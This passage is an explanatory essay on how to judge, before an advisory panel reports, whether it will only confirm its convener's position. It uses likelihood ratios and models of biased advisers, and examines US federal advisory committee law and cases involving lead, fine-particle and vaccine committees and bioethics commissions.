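# How to tell, before an advisory panel reports, whether it will only confirm what its convener already thinks

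## What is a confirmatory panel, and why does its agreement tell us little?

An advisory panel is a group of people that a government, company or international body asks for advice on a decision it will make itself. The panel may be called a commission, committee, council, board or task force, but the name is a poor guide to how it works. Its convener is the person or organisation that sets it up and receives its advice. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Hemel, 2020) reports that more than 75,000 outside experts sit on over 1,000 panels in the US federal government alone, and that agencies use them for "second opinions" alongside the views of their own staff.

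Some conveners appoint confirmatory panels, which would endorse the convener's existing position almost regardless of whether it is sound. We learn little from such a panel's agreement, because a second opinion is useful only if it could have differed from the first. An independent panel's verdict depends on the evidence, so it is much more likely to endorse a sound position than an unsound one. Both kinds of panel may make the same recommendation and have equally distinguished members, so the way the convener built the panel is a better guide to which kind it is than the report.

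A convener can build much of a panel's agreement into its charter, the document that sets the panel's task, powers, membership and lifetime. Some conveners call it the terms of reference or the mandate. If it asks how best to expand a programme, the members have no natural place in their report to recommend closing it. The secretariat is the staff who gather material, run the meetings and often draft the report. Members usually have full-time jobs elsewhere, so much of what they learn about the question comes through the secretariat. The chair runs the discussion, judges when the members have agreed, and usually speaks for the panel afterwards. A convener who writes the charter, employs the secretariat and picks the chair therefore has a good deal of influence over the outcome before the members read any evidence.

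### Why conveners appoint panels

The obvious reason to convene a panel is to learn something, but the people who know most may want something different from the convener. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, trace this problem to Max Weber, who described rulers trying to use experts' knowledge without handing power to the experts. In their model, a leader can consult an adviser who is politically close to her but knows less, one who knows more but whose politics are further from hers, or both. If both are only slightly biased, she should consult both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, she should consult only that adviser, because advisers find it harder to be truthful when she is also listening to someone else. If the bias grows further, she should consult only the politically closer adviser.

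Conveners also appoint panels to persuade other people. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, show that the best adviser for this purpose can differ from the one who would teach the convener most. In their model, a policy maker is biased towards a project, and the rest of its value is a number that only the adviser knows. The adviser is also biased and can say only "good" or "bad".

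Suppose the policy maker's bias is +2 and the unknown number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. She wants to go ahead whenever the number is above −2. An adviser whose bias is also +2 will say "good" in exactly those cases, so for learning, no adviser is better than one who shares her outlook. An adviser with a bias of −8 is useless to her because she goes ahead even when he says "bad". He says it whenever the number is below 8, and those numbers average −1, which does not outweigh her bias of +2.

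Suppose that parliament must approve the project, and that the member with the deciding vote has a bias of −5. When the friendly adviser says "good", the number averages 4, and the member votes no. When an adviser with a bias of −2 says "good", the number averages 6, and the member votes yes. A policy maker who needs to win over sceptics therefore has a reason to appoint an adviser more sceptical than she is.

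All this assumes that the member of parliament knows the adviser's bias. Outside the model, the audience often doesn't, which gives a convener a motive to appoint a confirmatory panel. If the audience mistakes a friendly panel for a neutral one, the panel's approval persuades them as a sceptic's would, and the convener avoids the risk that a sceptic would disagree.

Conveners may also want delay or protection from blame. An official can decline to answer a question for as long as a commission is studying it. A convener who wants only delay may be happy with an independent panel, because the argument may have cooled by the time it reports. An official who followed expert advice also has a defence if the decision turns out badly, but only if the advice matched the decision. Conveners seldom announce their motives, and most probably have several at once, which is a reason to look at how they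 set up the panel rather than at their stated reasons for doing so.

### The American rules

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to regulate advisory panels, which had multiplied and whose work outsiders could not easily see. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), quotes a Senate report from that year which warned that influence "not in the public interest" could reach officials through panels that nobody was watching. The Act covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or manages to get collective advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives required 3%.

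Under the Act (U.S. Code, 2024), a committee may not meet until its charter has been filed. The charter must state the committee's objectives and scope, its duties, the official it reports to, the agency that will support it, and its estimated yearly cost. Most committees expire after two years unless the convener renews them or a statute sets a different term.

Meetings must be announced in advance and open to the public, and interested people may file statements. The agency must let the public inspect the committee's drafts, working papers and minutes as well as its final reports. The minutes must record what members discussed and concluded, and the chair must certify them.

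The Act also requires a "fairly balanced" membership, taking into account both the members' opinions and the work the committee has to do. The last provision is the most relevant to confirmatory panels. It calls for safeguards to keep special interests and the appointing authority, meaning the convener, from inappropriately influencing the advice, which should come from the committee's "independent judgment".

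The same statute leaves the convener several means of control. An agency official must call or approve every meeting, must attend it, and may adjourn it if the official thinks the public interest requires it. The official also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees. The agency normally provides the support staff. Moy (2005) points out in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members* that members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute or other founding document provides otherwise. Moy also notes that neither the Act nor its regulations define "fairly balanced" or forbid an agency to consider a candidate's party.

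Courts have done little to fill that gap. In a 1989 case, consumer advocates unsuccessfully challenged a food safety committee. Six of its eighteen members worked in the food industry and six for federal agencies, and it had no consumer representative with public health expertise. One of the judges, Laurence Silberman, thought that courts should not sort opinions into a few categories and check the proportions. Walters (2012), in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, found that federal appeals courts were split on whether they may rule on balance at all, and that those that do defer heavily to the agency. Agencies also lacked guidance on balance. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in 2004 that official guidance did not address what information would help an agency assess a candidate's point of view.

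The openness rules also have gaps. ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on its own procedures, found that over most of 2011 committees closed 71% of their meetings completely and fully opened only 25%. Closing a meeting can be proper, since the law lists permissible reasons and requires a written justification, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone objected. ACUS also described agencies using "work-arounds" to stay outside the Act. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee don't have to follow the open-meeting rule, and neither do groups that a private contractor assembles and runs. Disputes over whether a group falls under the Act can end in litigation. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the Energy Department's Climate Working Group had been subject to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated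 Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

A committee can therefore comply with FACA and still be confirmatory. The Act is useful to a forecaster mainly because it makes public the charter, roster, agenda and minutes, which conveners elsewhere can keep private. It does not cover company boards, United Nations panels or the commissions of other countries.

### How much a verdict is worth

The definitions of confirmatory and independent panels turn on two probabilities: how often a panel would endorse the convener's position if the position were sound, and how often it would endorse it if the position were unsound. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a yes. The likelihood ratio of a no is the same division for rejections. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds that the position is sound by the ratio for the verdict that came in:

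odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

Take two invented panels and a reader who starts out at 50%, thinking the convener's position as likely to be sound as not.

| | Panel A (independent) | Panel B (confirmatory) |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a sound position | 85% | 99% |
| Endorses an unsound position | 25% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Belief after a yes | 77% | 52% |
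| Likelihood ratio of a no | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Belief after a no | 17% | 9% |

Counting cases gives the same results. Imagine 200 positions, of which 100 are sound. Panel A endorses 85 of the sound positions and 25 of the unsound ones, so 77% of the positions it endorses are sound. Of the 90 it rejects, 17% are sound. Panel B endorses 99 of the sound positions and 90 of the unsound ones, so 52% of the positions it endorses are sound, hardly more than the 50% the reader started with. It rejects only 11 positions, one of which is sound.

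Panel B does turn down one unsound position in ten, perhaps when the flaw is too obvious for even the convener's friends to overlook. But a convener who followed Panel A's recommendations would be right 80% of the time, while one who followed Panel B's would be right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

A high rate of agreement does not by itself make the ratio small. A panel that endorsed 99% of sound positions and 30% of unsound ones would agree with its convener often, yet its yes would have a ratio of 3.3, about as good as Panel A's. A panel that endorsed 95% of all positions, sound or not, would have a ratio of exactly one for both verdicts, so neither verdict would be evidence about whether a position was sound. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013), which models partisan pundits mathematically, proves a corresponding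 result that if the truth does not affect how likely a pundit is to publish any given message, a listener who knows this should not change their mind.

### Calvert's case for friendly advice

In the bottom row of the table, Panel B's no is stronger evidence than Panel A's. It takes the reader from 50% down to 9%, while Panel A's takes the reader only to 17%. The political scientist Randall Calvert built on this asymmetry in *The value of biased information* (1985). He concluded that a rational decision-maker with imperfect advice should, in certain reasonable circumstances, seek out advisers who lean the same way, although the conventional view was that a good adviser is neutral. His conclusion holds even if friendly advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected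 recommendation from a biased adviser, such as an old ally's plea to drop a plan, alerts a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

For a convener who starts at 50%, Panel B is still much the worse panel to consult, because it almost never says no, which is its informative verdict. Panel B can be more useful when the convener is already fairly sure. Suppose the convener starts at 85% and will go ahead with any position that is more likely sound than not. A no from Panel A lowers the belief to 53%, and the convener still goes ahead, so Panel A's advice is worthless here because neither verdict could change the decision. A no from Panel B lowers the belief to 36%, and the convener stops. Suen (2004) makes the same point in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, arguing that overcoming a strong belief takes strong evidence, so an adviser who recommends the alternative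 too readily is not much use to someone who holds such a belief.

When the convener is confident, Panel B will say no in only about 2% of cases. Following its advice raises the convener's share of right decisions from 85% to a little under 86%. Panel A's advice does not raise it at all, so Calvert's point holds, but in this example the difference between the panels is less than one percentage point.

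Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, later studied when a friendly source is the better choice. They model a person who can keep consulting sources before acting, where each source leans towards one answer. A source always supports the answer it leans towards when that answer is true, and usually supports it when it is false. Its support therefore moves belief only a little, while its contradiction proves the answer false. This is Panel B with the 99% rounded up to 100%. The friendly source is best for people who are already fairly certain and want to finish quickly. When information is easy to get, people who are unsure do better with the source that leans against them, taking longer but making fewer mistakes.

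In other models, opposition has a stronger advantage. In *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased* (2020), the decision-maker can consult several independent sources, and the best are those with the greatest possible bias against the answer that already looks likely. The equivalent panel would be made up of harsh critics who reject every unsound position and quite a few sound ones. An endorsement from any one of them shows that the position is sound, and the chance that they all wrongly reject a sound position shrinks exponentially as their number grows. A simulation in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compared three types of adviser. The most informative was the one whose bias ran against that of the person being advised, with a score of 15.78, against 14.74 for an unbiased adviser and 14.63 for one who shared the person's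 bias, though the margin is modest.

Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to find evidence but discloses less of it. On balance, they find it best to choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. Krishna and Morgan (1999) study two perfectly informed experts with interests of their own. Consulting both rather than one never helps if they lean in the same direction and always helps if they lean in opposite directions, though consulting two extremists does not help. Their model has only two experts, but it gives a reason to discount a long list of signatures when all the signatories began with the same leaning.

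These disagreements matter less to readers of a public report than they might seem to. Calvert's friendly adviser is valuable to someone who knows the adviser is friendly, hears the rare no directly, and is prepared to act on it. A minister consulting an old ally in private may meet all those conditions. The public reading a commission's report often doesn't know how friendly the members were, and mostly sees yeses. Suen's warning applies to the minister too. People who prefer like-minded advisers will mostly hear their beliefs confirmed, and if information is costly, the resulting bias can last forever.

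### Two ways to lose a no

A panel can fail to warn anyone for two quite separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

One way a panel can fail is that its members will not say no. They may share the convener's view, depend on the convener's money, hope for reappointment, or have a charter that leaves out the question. Panel B fails this way, so nobody, including the convener, learns anything from it.

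The other is that the members say no and the public never hears of it. The convener shelves the report, delays it past the decision, or has the secretariat soften the wording until a rejection reads like an endorsement with reservations. In this case the convener does learn the members' honest view, but everyone else sees a distorted sample of what panels advise.

Even a good panel's agreement becomes weaker evidence if someone edits its report or announces it selectively. Suppose Panel A works as before, but editing turns half of its rejections into endorsements. Readers will then see a yes for 92.5% of sound positions and 62.5% of unsound ones, so a yes that used to raise belief to 77% now raises it to only 60%. Or suppose a convener quietly commissions three panels like Panel A, each judging independently, and announces only one that agreed. At least one will agree with an unsound position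 58% of the time, and with a sound one nearly always. A reader who knew about the practice should move only to 63%, but one who didn't would mistakenly move to 77%.

If the convener buries only rejections, a published endorsement keeps its full value. Someone who knows that the panel was due to report in June can take a missing report as a sign of rejection. FACA's requirements for filed charters and advance notice of meetings therefore matter for publication, because they let the public notice when a report is missing. The fair balance requirement addresses a different problem, members who will not say no. The public needs both protections, because a convener can bury the objections of a balanced panel, and a published report is worth little if no member was going to object.

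### Why agreement proves little about the panel, and why to judge early

A panel's agreement is weak evidence that its convener packed it. Conveners are often right, so independent panels often agree with them. If 50% of a convener's positions are sound, Panel A endorses 55% of all the convener's positions. If the convener is careful and 90% are sound, Panel A endorses 79%.

Suppose a reader thinks a given panel is equally likely to be like A or like B, and that the position is as likely to be sound as not. A yes then raises the probability that the panel is confirmatory from 50% to 63%, which is only weak evidence. A no is far more informative about the panel, since it lowers the probability to 11%. After five yeses on unrelated positions, each as likely to be sound as not, the reader should be about 94% sure that the panel is confirmatory. But few panels report five times, and if the convener's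 positions are mostly sound, five yeses raise the probability only to about 75%.

A worse problem with judging a panel by its verdict is that two readers can see the same yes and reach different conclusions about the panel, without either making an error, only because they disagree about the position. A reader who thought the position only 10% likely to be sound should end up 75% confident that the panel was confirmatory, while one who thought it 90% likely to be sound should end up 55% confident. The opponent then says that the panel was packed and its endorsement can be ignored, and the supporter says that the panel was fine. Both are using their opinion of the position to decide how much weight to give the evidence about it.

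Before the report appears, the two readers have the same evidence about the panel and no verdict to argue over, so they can first agree on how likely the panel is to be confirmatory. That number then determines how far the verdict should move their views of the position. If A and B are equally likely, a yes raises a reader's confidence in the position from 50% to 62%. If the warning signs have already raised the chance of a confirmatory panel to 80%, the same yes raises it only to 56%. It is harder to work out how far several warning signs together should raise that chance.

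Committing early also guards against counting every outcome as a win. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about how people should react to car advertisements, says that, before new information arrives, we should not expect it on average to move an estimate in either direction. Panel B fits this principle because its small rise, which happens 94.5% of the time, is balanced by a large fall the other 5.5%. A company that plans to announce that its advisory board has vindicated it should therefore be able to say beforehand what else the board might conclude and how far that would lower the company's confidence. If nothing the board could say would lower it, the board's agreement is not evidence that the company is right.

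Judging a panel before it reports also gives the convener a chance to fix it. A convener who hears that the charter leaves out the main question, or that no member has ever criticised the policy under review, can still rewrite the charter or appoint someone else. Once the report is out, the same complaint is only a reason to disbelieve it.

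## Does the way members are chosen predict what a panel will say?

A convener usually names a panel's members months before the panel reports, so an outsider can examine the roster early. The roster helps predict the report only if conveners tend to appoint people who already lean their way and those people then recommend what the convener wanted. Researchers have studied the appointments of thousands of members in the United States and Norway. The evidence about recommendations comes from a handful of cases, but in some of them groups with different members answered the same question, so we can see how much the choice of members mattered.

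### The politics of the people appointed

Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 people who served on US federal committees between the 1997 and 2017 fiscal years, under four presidents. They used campaign donations to score members' politics, so someone who gave mostly to left-wing candidates got a left-leaning score. The 1,081 members with scores leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although the law requires every committee to be fairly balanced.

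Feinstein and Hemel then used regressions to test whether members' politics resembled those of the party in the White House, the sitting Congress, or the Congress that had created the committee. Members' views followed the party in the White House. That makes sense, because agency heads appoint most members and can usually dismiss them.

The study's main weakness is that more than half the sample had no score. The members with scores were campaign donors, who probably care more about politics than people who don't donate. If the views of the 1,419 unscored members did not change from one president to the next, the shift across the whole sample would be only 43% of the shift among the donors. Some of the pattern may also arise because experts are readier to accept invitations from a government they like. Anyone accusing a convener of favouritism would have to rule this out, but it doesn't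 matter for a forecast, because the panel leans the same way in either case.

Agencies also use committees more when their staff are likely to object. Feinstein and Hemel compared how sixteen cabinet-level agencies created, funded and used committees over two decades with the politics of the agencies' career civil servants. Agency heads were more likely to convene policy committees where the staff leaned left under Republican presidents, as at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and where the staff leaned right under Democratic presidents, as at the Pentagon. Feinstein and Hemel call the committees a "shallow state", which political appointees use as a counterweight to the "deep state" of permanent officials.

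A forecaster can check whether an agency's own experts had advised against a plan before its political head appointed a panel to review it. If so, the head had both a motive to find a different answer and the power to choose who would give it.

Partisan appointments are harder to find in Norway, because its civil service recruits on merit and its commissions have a reputation for compromise. In a draft paper, *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, Forum and Hesstvedt (2025) matched some 15,000 commission members against lists of everyone who stood in Norwegian local and national elections from 1972 to 2023, and found that 25% had a party affiliation. The true share is probably higher, since many party members never stand for election. This method can identify party members whom the government appointed as independent experts, which earlier research could not do because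 it recorded only the post a member held at the time.

Forum and Hesstvedt then followed the seven parties that held office in those years across 1,639 commissions, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party's chance of having a member on a commission rises from 30% to 42% when it enters government, while the chance for parties whose position has not changed rises from 30% to 34%. Something other than taking office seems to have raised every party's chance by four points, so the estimated effect of taking office is the remaining eight. In the actual data, entering government did raise a party's chance. The effect was clearer for parties with strong ideological preferences and for commissions appointed just after a new cabinet formed. There was only weak evidence that it was larger when the government was strong in parliament.

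Norwegian governments also appoint plenty of opponents. A party's representation on commissions rises and falls with its share of seats in parliament, whoever is in power. Forum and Hesstvedt write in their abstract that party-affiliated members came more often from the governing parties, but in their introduction that members from governing and opposition parties were equally common. In either case, a Norwegian commission is much more mixed than one a government has filled with its friends.

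Both studies measure who sat on panels, not what the panels recommended. A toxicologist may donate to a party for reasons unrelated to toxicology, and may reject that party's plans when the evidence is against them. But when a panel votes, even a modest lean in its membership can matter a good deal. Suppose 15 members vote independently and the majority decides. If each has a 50% chance of favouring the convener's position, the panel backs it half the time. If the convener chooses members with a 60% chance, the panel backs it 79% of the time, and with a 70% chance, 95% of the time. Real members listen to each other and to the evidence, so the effect will often be smaller. The only way to find out how large it is would be to look at what panels did after conveners changed their members.

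### The lead committee

In 1991 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set the level of lead in a child's blood that should cause concern at 10 micrograms per decilitre. By 2002 some researchers had found harm below that level, and CDC's advisory committee on childhood lead poisoning was due to consider whether to lower it. George W. Bush's health department then turned down candidates whom CDC staff had proposed, including a researcher who had published evidence of harm at lower levels. It appointed its own candidates, including a doctor who had testified for a paint manufacturer in a lawsuit over lead.

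In 2005 CDC kept the threshold at 10 micrograms. Feinstein and Hemel count this as a case of political appointees using a committee to override opposition from career staff. In 2012, under Barack Obama, a committee with different members recommended replacing the threshold with a reference value that would identify the 2.5% of young children with the most lead in their blood. That value was 5 micrograms at the time. CDC accepted the recommendation.

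Anyone who knew in 2002 about the rejected candidates could have predicted the 2005 result. That is less impressive than it sounds, because committees often leave an existing standard alone, and by 2012 there was more evidence of harm. In 2005 CDC accepted that lead probably harmed children at levels below 10, but kept the threshold for practical reasons. Doctors had no effective treatment for children with such low levels, laboratories could not measure them reliably enough to classify each child, and no lower number was clearly safe. If the new members made a difference, they affected the recommendation more than the account of the evidence, so a good literature review may not show that a panel's advice was unaffected by how its members were chosen.

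### The clean air committee

EPA's clean air committee is a better comparison, because groups with different members judged the same limit within a few years of each other, two of them within months. By law, the committee's seven members advise EPA on whether its limits for common air pollutants protect public health. The limit the groups judged was an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs.

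A larger panel of specialists normally helped the committee with each pollutant. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then EPA's acting head under Donald Trump, disbanded the particulate panel, which had about twenty members, and named several new members to the committee itself. In April 2019 the new committee asked the agency to bring the panel back or appoint one with similar expertise, so the new members were at least willing to tell EPA they needed more help. The agency instead gave them a pool of consultants they could send written questions to.

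The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted a meeting of the old panel near Washington in October 2019, a year after the panel's dismissal. The panel reviewed the same draft documents as the official committee.

| Reviewers | Who had chosen them | View of the annual limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel, October 2019 | EPA under Obama | Too weak; lower it to between 8 and 10 |
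| Official committee, December 2019 | EPA under Trump | Majority: evidence does not justify a change |
| Official committee, March 2022 | EPA under Biden | Too weak; most members favoured 8 to 10 |

EPA kept the limit in 2020. In 2021 its new head, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee and appointed another. In 2024, after receiving the new committee's advice, the agency lowered the limit to 9.

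Each official committee gave advice that suited the administration that had appointed it. The 2022 committee had newer studies to consider, which may explain part of the change. But newer studies can't explain the disagreement in late 2019, when two groups read the same drafts and came to opposite conclusions about the same number. The choice of members decided which conclusion became EPA's official advice.

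The comparison doesn't show which group was right. A convener had chosen the dismissed members too, and they had a motive to show that their dismissal mattered. But EPA's career staff had also concluded in a draft that the limit might be too weak, and a minority on the official committee agreed with the staff, which counts in the dismissed members' favour. Before the episode ended, Feinstein and Hemel had identified this committee as a case of political appointees using advisers against career staff.

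### The vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and appointed a new committee. The committee has advised CDC on vaccines since 1964, and federal law uses its recommendations to determine which vaccines insurers and public health programmes must cover.

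Kennedy said that the old committee had become little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine and had never recommended against one. But vaccines had normally passed the drug regulator's review before they reached the committee, so even an independent panel would have recommended most of them. The committee had also decided against some vaccines. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation for the first rotavirus vaccine after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and in 2016 it advised doctors not to use the nasal-spray flu vaccine because it was working poorly.

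Kennedy announced the first new members two days after the dismissals. The federal judge Brian Murphy compared this with the usual procedure in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That procedure took about two years. CDC asked dozens of medical organisations, academic centres and former members for names. Candidates sent in a CV, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months, so his search must have been shorter, and the department never published the customary notice inviting nominations.

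Under the committee's charter, members must have expertise in vaccines, immunisation or closely related work. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 people then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of the six had joined so recently that Murphy assumed they were qualified. The others included a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist, an emergency doctor and a professor of operations management. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and that they had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy did not doubt their standing in their own fields, but thought the committee needed people who knew about vaccines.

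The medical groups that sued Kennedy challenged three of the new committee's votes. In June 2025 the committee recommended against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it ended the routine recommendation of COVID vaccines for adults and children, leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether newborns should get the hepatitis B vaccine if the mother tests negative for the virus.

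All three votes made official advice more sceptical of vaccines, as one would have predicted in June from what was already public. Kennedy's position was on record, and in May he had told CDC, without consulting the old committee, to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. An outsider could also see that he had kept nobody from the old committee, that the search for new members had been short, and that few of them had worked on vaccines.

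The votes are still an imperfect test of whether the choice of members predicts a panel's advice. The medical groups chose which votes to challenge, and they had no reason to pick any that went against Kennedy. A working group of the old committee was leaning towards narrower advice on COVID vaccines in the spring of 2025, so the COVID vote might have gone the same way with the old members. The hepatitis B vote is better evidence because it reversed long-standing advice, although three of the new members opposed it.

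In January 2026 the department cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without the committee, even though Kennedy had by then chosen every member. This suggests that the department wasn't relying on the committee to help it decide.

On 16 March 2026, Murphy suspended the January cut, the new appointments and all the new committee's votes (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). Murphy acknowledged that courts usually defer to agencies on whether a committee is balanced, but found that the medical groups were likely to prove that this one broke FACA's fair balance rule.

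But Murphy relied on the members' lack of expertise and the hurried selection, so he did not need to decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee. The ruling therefore leaves open how a court would treat a panel of well-qualified people chosen because they agreed with the convener. Such a panel would be harder to challenge and could be just as likely to confirm what the convener already thinks.

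The government appealed only the block on 13 of the appointees. Its lawyers argued in *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) that the appeal court might find that the medical groups had no right to sue over the appointments, or that an appointment is not the kind of final decision that courts can review. According to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Murphy had also asked both sides whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had taken the committee outside FACA. The medical groups answered that it had not, because the committee's recommendations affect insurance only once CDC's director adopts them.

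The appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that some of them had doubts about how Murphy had drafted the order. Chief Judge David Barron said that it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The order was meant to remedy an allegedly packed panel, but it had left the committee with too few members to vote. The committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since March. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

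### Screening members before appointing them

Murphy could fault the selection because CDC had a written procedure for it. Many agencies have had no procedure for judging what their candidates think. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined six departments and agencies that rely heavily on scientific panels and three agencies inside the health department, looking closely at one committee in each. CDC's lead committee was one of the nine, though GAO did not rule on whether any of them was balanced. Only EPA consistently collected information about the views of the experts it appointed and used it to balance its committees. The others often had no systematic knowledge of what their members had already said in public about the matter before them.

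GAO also found that the departments of agriculture, energy and the interior appointed most or all of their panel members as "representatives". A representative speaks for an interest group, such as an industry or a trade union, and does not have to go through the conflict-of-interest review required of experts who advise on the government's behalf. These departments were appointing such experts as representatives, so nobody was checking what stake they had in the panel's conclusions.

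GAO recommended that agencies invite the public to nominate members, follow a written process for collecting information on candidates' interests and opinions, and interview each candidate using a set list of questions. For controversial subjects, it recommended publishing the proposed roster and asking for comments before confirming it. Public comment on the roster is probably the most useful of these practices to a forecaster, because outsiders who know the field can point out a missing viewpoint while the convener can still add someone.

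None of this stops a convener who wants a panel that will confirm its views. An agency that knows what each candidate thinks can more easily balance a committee, but it can also more easily pack one. EPA had the best screening of the nine in 2004, but its political leaders still remade its clean air committee in 2018 and again in 2021. Nazzaro (2008), in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, told Congress that the General Services Administration, which oversees the system of committees, had agreed with GAO's advice on balance but had issued no guidance four years later because it doubted that it could make agencies comply. In December 2025 the government dropped a rule that had required agencies to write a balance plan when they created or renewed a committee.

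Public nominations and published criteria make packing easier to see. A convener who normally uses such a procedure but abandons it for one panel gives a stronger warning sign than one who never had it. Kennedy's department had an online application process, a balance plan and a steering committee, and apparently used none of them in the usual way. Murphy treated the change as strong evidence of a breach, and a forecaster could have done the same nine months earlier.

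### Should an elected government choose its own advisers?

Some people will see nothing wrong with much of this, because voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and advisers who oppose it may slow or weaken it. Career officials also have opinions of their own, and no one voted for them. Feinstein and Hemel think committees whose membership changes with elections can make agencies more responsive to voters and so give their decisions more legitimacy. Kennedy's department made a version of this argument in 2025, when it said that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority of the vaccine committee until 2028. Bush faced a similar dispute over the President's Council on Bioethics.

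The argument for choosing members who share the government's views is a good one when the panel's job is to advise on how to reach a goal the government has already chosen. A government that wants to expand nuclear power can reasonably ask people who support nuclear power how to do it. The argument is much weaker when the question is factual, such as whether breathing air with 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter shortens lives. The answer doesn't depend on which party is in power, and a panel chosen for its loyalty can't give an independent opinion on it.

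Most real questions mix fact and priorities. In the lead case, how much harm a given amount of lead does was a question of fact, but when to intervene was partly a question of priorities. A convener can give the factual question to people chosen for their expertise and decide the priorities itself. If it instead puts both to a panel of allies and presents the answers as expert findings, it is using the panel's authority on the facts to support a choice about priorities.

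Congress also shapes these panels through law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires their membership to be fairly balanced, and Feinstein and Hemel suggest that Congress could set more specific rules, such as a required balance between the political parties. Congress tied insurance coverage to the vaccine committee's recommendations, which gave the committee a role that a health secretary can't simply take over.

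A government may openly appoint allies, but it does harm if it calls them independent. A government that needs other people's votes also has a practical reason to appoint some opponents, as in Letterie and Swank's model. Forum and Hesstvedt give this as one reason why Norwegian governments, which often lack a majority in parliament, put opposition politicians on their commissions, because parties that helped write a proposal are more likely to vote for it.

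## Did US bioethics commissions tell presidents what they wanted to hear?

Since 1974 the US government has repeatedly appointed panels to advise it on the ethics of medicine and biology. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) compares seven national bodies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has set up others to answer single questions. Several of these panels considered nearly the same question, whether the government should support research on human embryos or on tissue from aborted fetuses. They served under presidents who disagreed about it, so we can check which panels went against the people who appointed them.

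### Commissions with little to contradict

In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The health secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed its eleven members, five of them researchers, and the health lawyer George Annas complained that the researchers would dominate. Capron thinks they did not simply defend their profession, although the commission accepted Congress's decision to leave oversight of studies to local boards made up mostly of researchers. Congress wanted advice on rules nobody had written yet, so the members had few official positions to confirm or contradict.

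The next body, the President's Commission (1980 to 1983), had members with staggered terms so that it could outlast the president who appointed it. Jimmy Carter chose the first eleven, and Ronald Reagan later filled eight vacancies. Capron, who directed its staff, recalls that some members arrived believing that doctors must never withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The members started from a point they all accepted, that patients may refuse treatment that would not give them an outcome they value, and those who had opposed withdrawal changed their minds while working on other questions about the end of life. Members of a panel that only confirms its convener's view would rarely have reason to change their minds.

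Congress later tried to appoint a committee of its own. Hostetler reported in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* that the twelve members of Congress who oversaw it disagreed so much about abortion that they could not fill its last two seats. The committee closed in 1990 without publishing a report.

Some panels investigated old wrongs, which no sitting president had much reason to defend. A committee under Bill Clinton studied government radiation experiments on people, and Barack Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2010 to 2016) reported on US research into sexually transmitted diseases in Guatemala in the 1940s. Obama's commission never had to decide whether the government should fund embryo research, because Obama had settled that himself in March 2009, eight months before creating it. A forecaster might have worried, though, that its charter allowed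 federal employees to be members, which earlier commissions' charters had not.

### Two panels chosen by NIH

In 1987 NIH scientists asked permission to transplant tissue from aborted fetuses into patients with Parkinson's disease. The director of NIH, James Wyngaarden, could have approved the work, but he referred it to the health department and wrote that its importance outweighed the risk of bad publicity. In March 1988 Robert Windom, an assistant health secretary in the Reagan administration, suspended federal funding for such transplants. He told NIH to ask outside advisers ten questions, most of them about the link with abortion.

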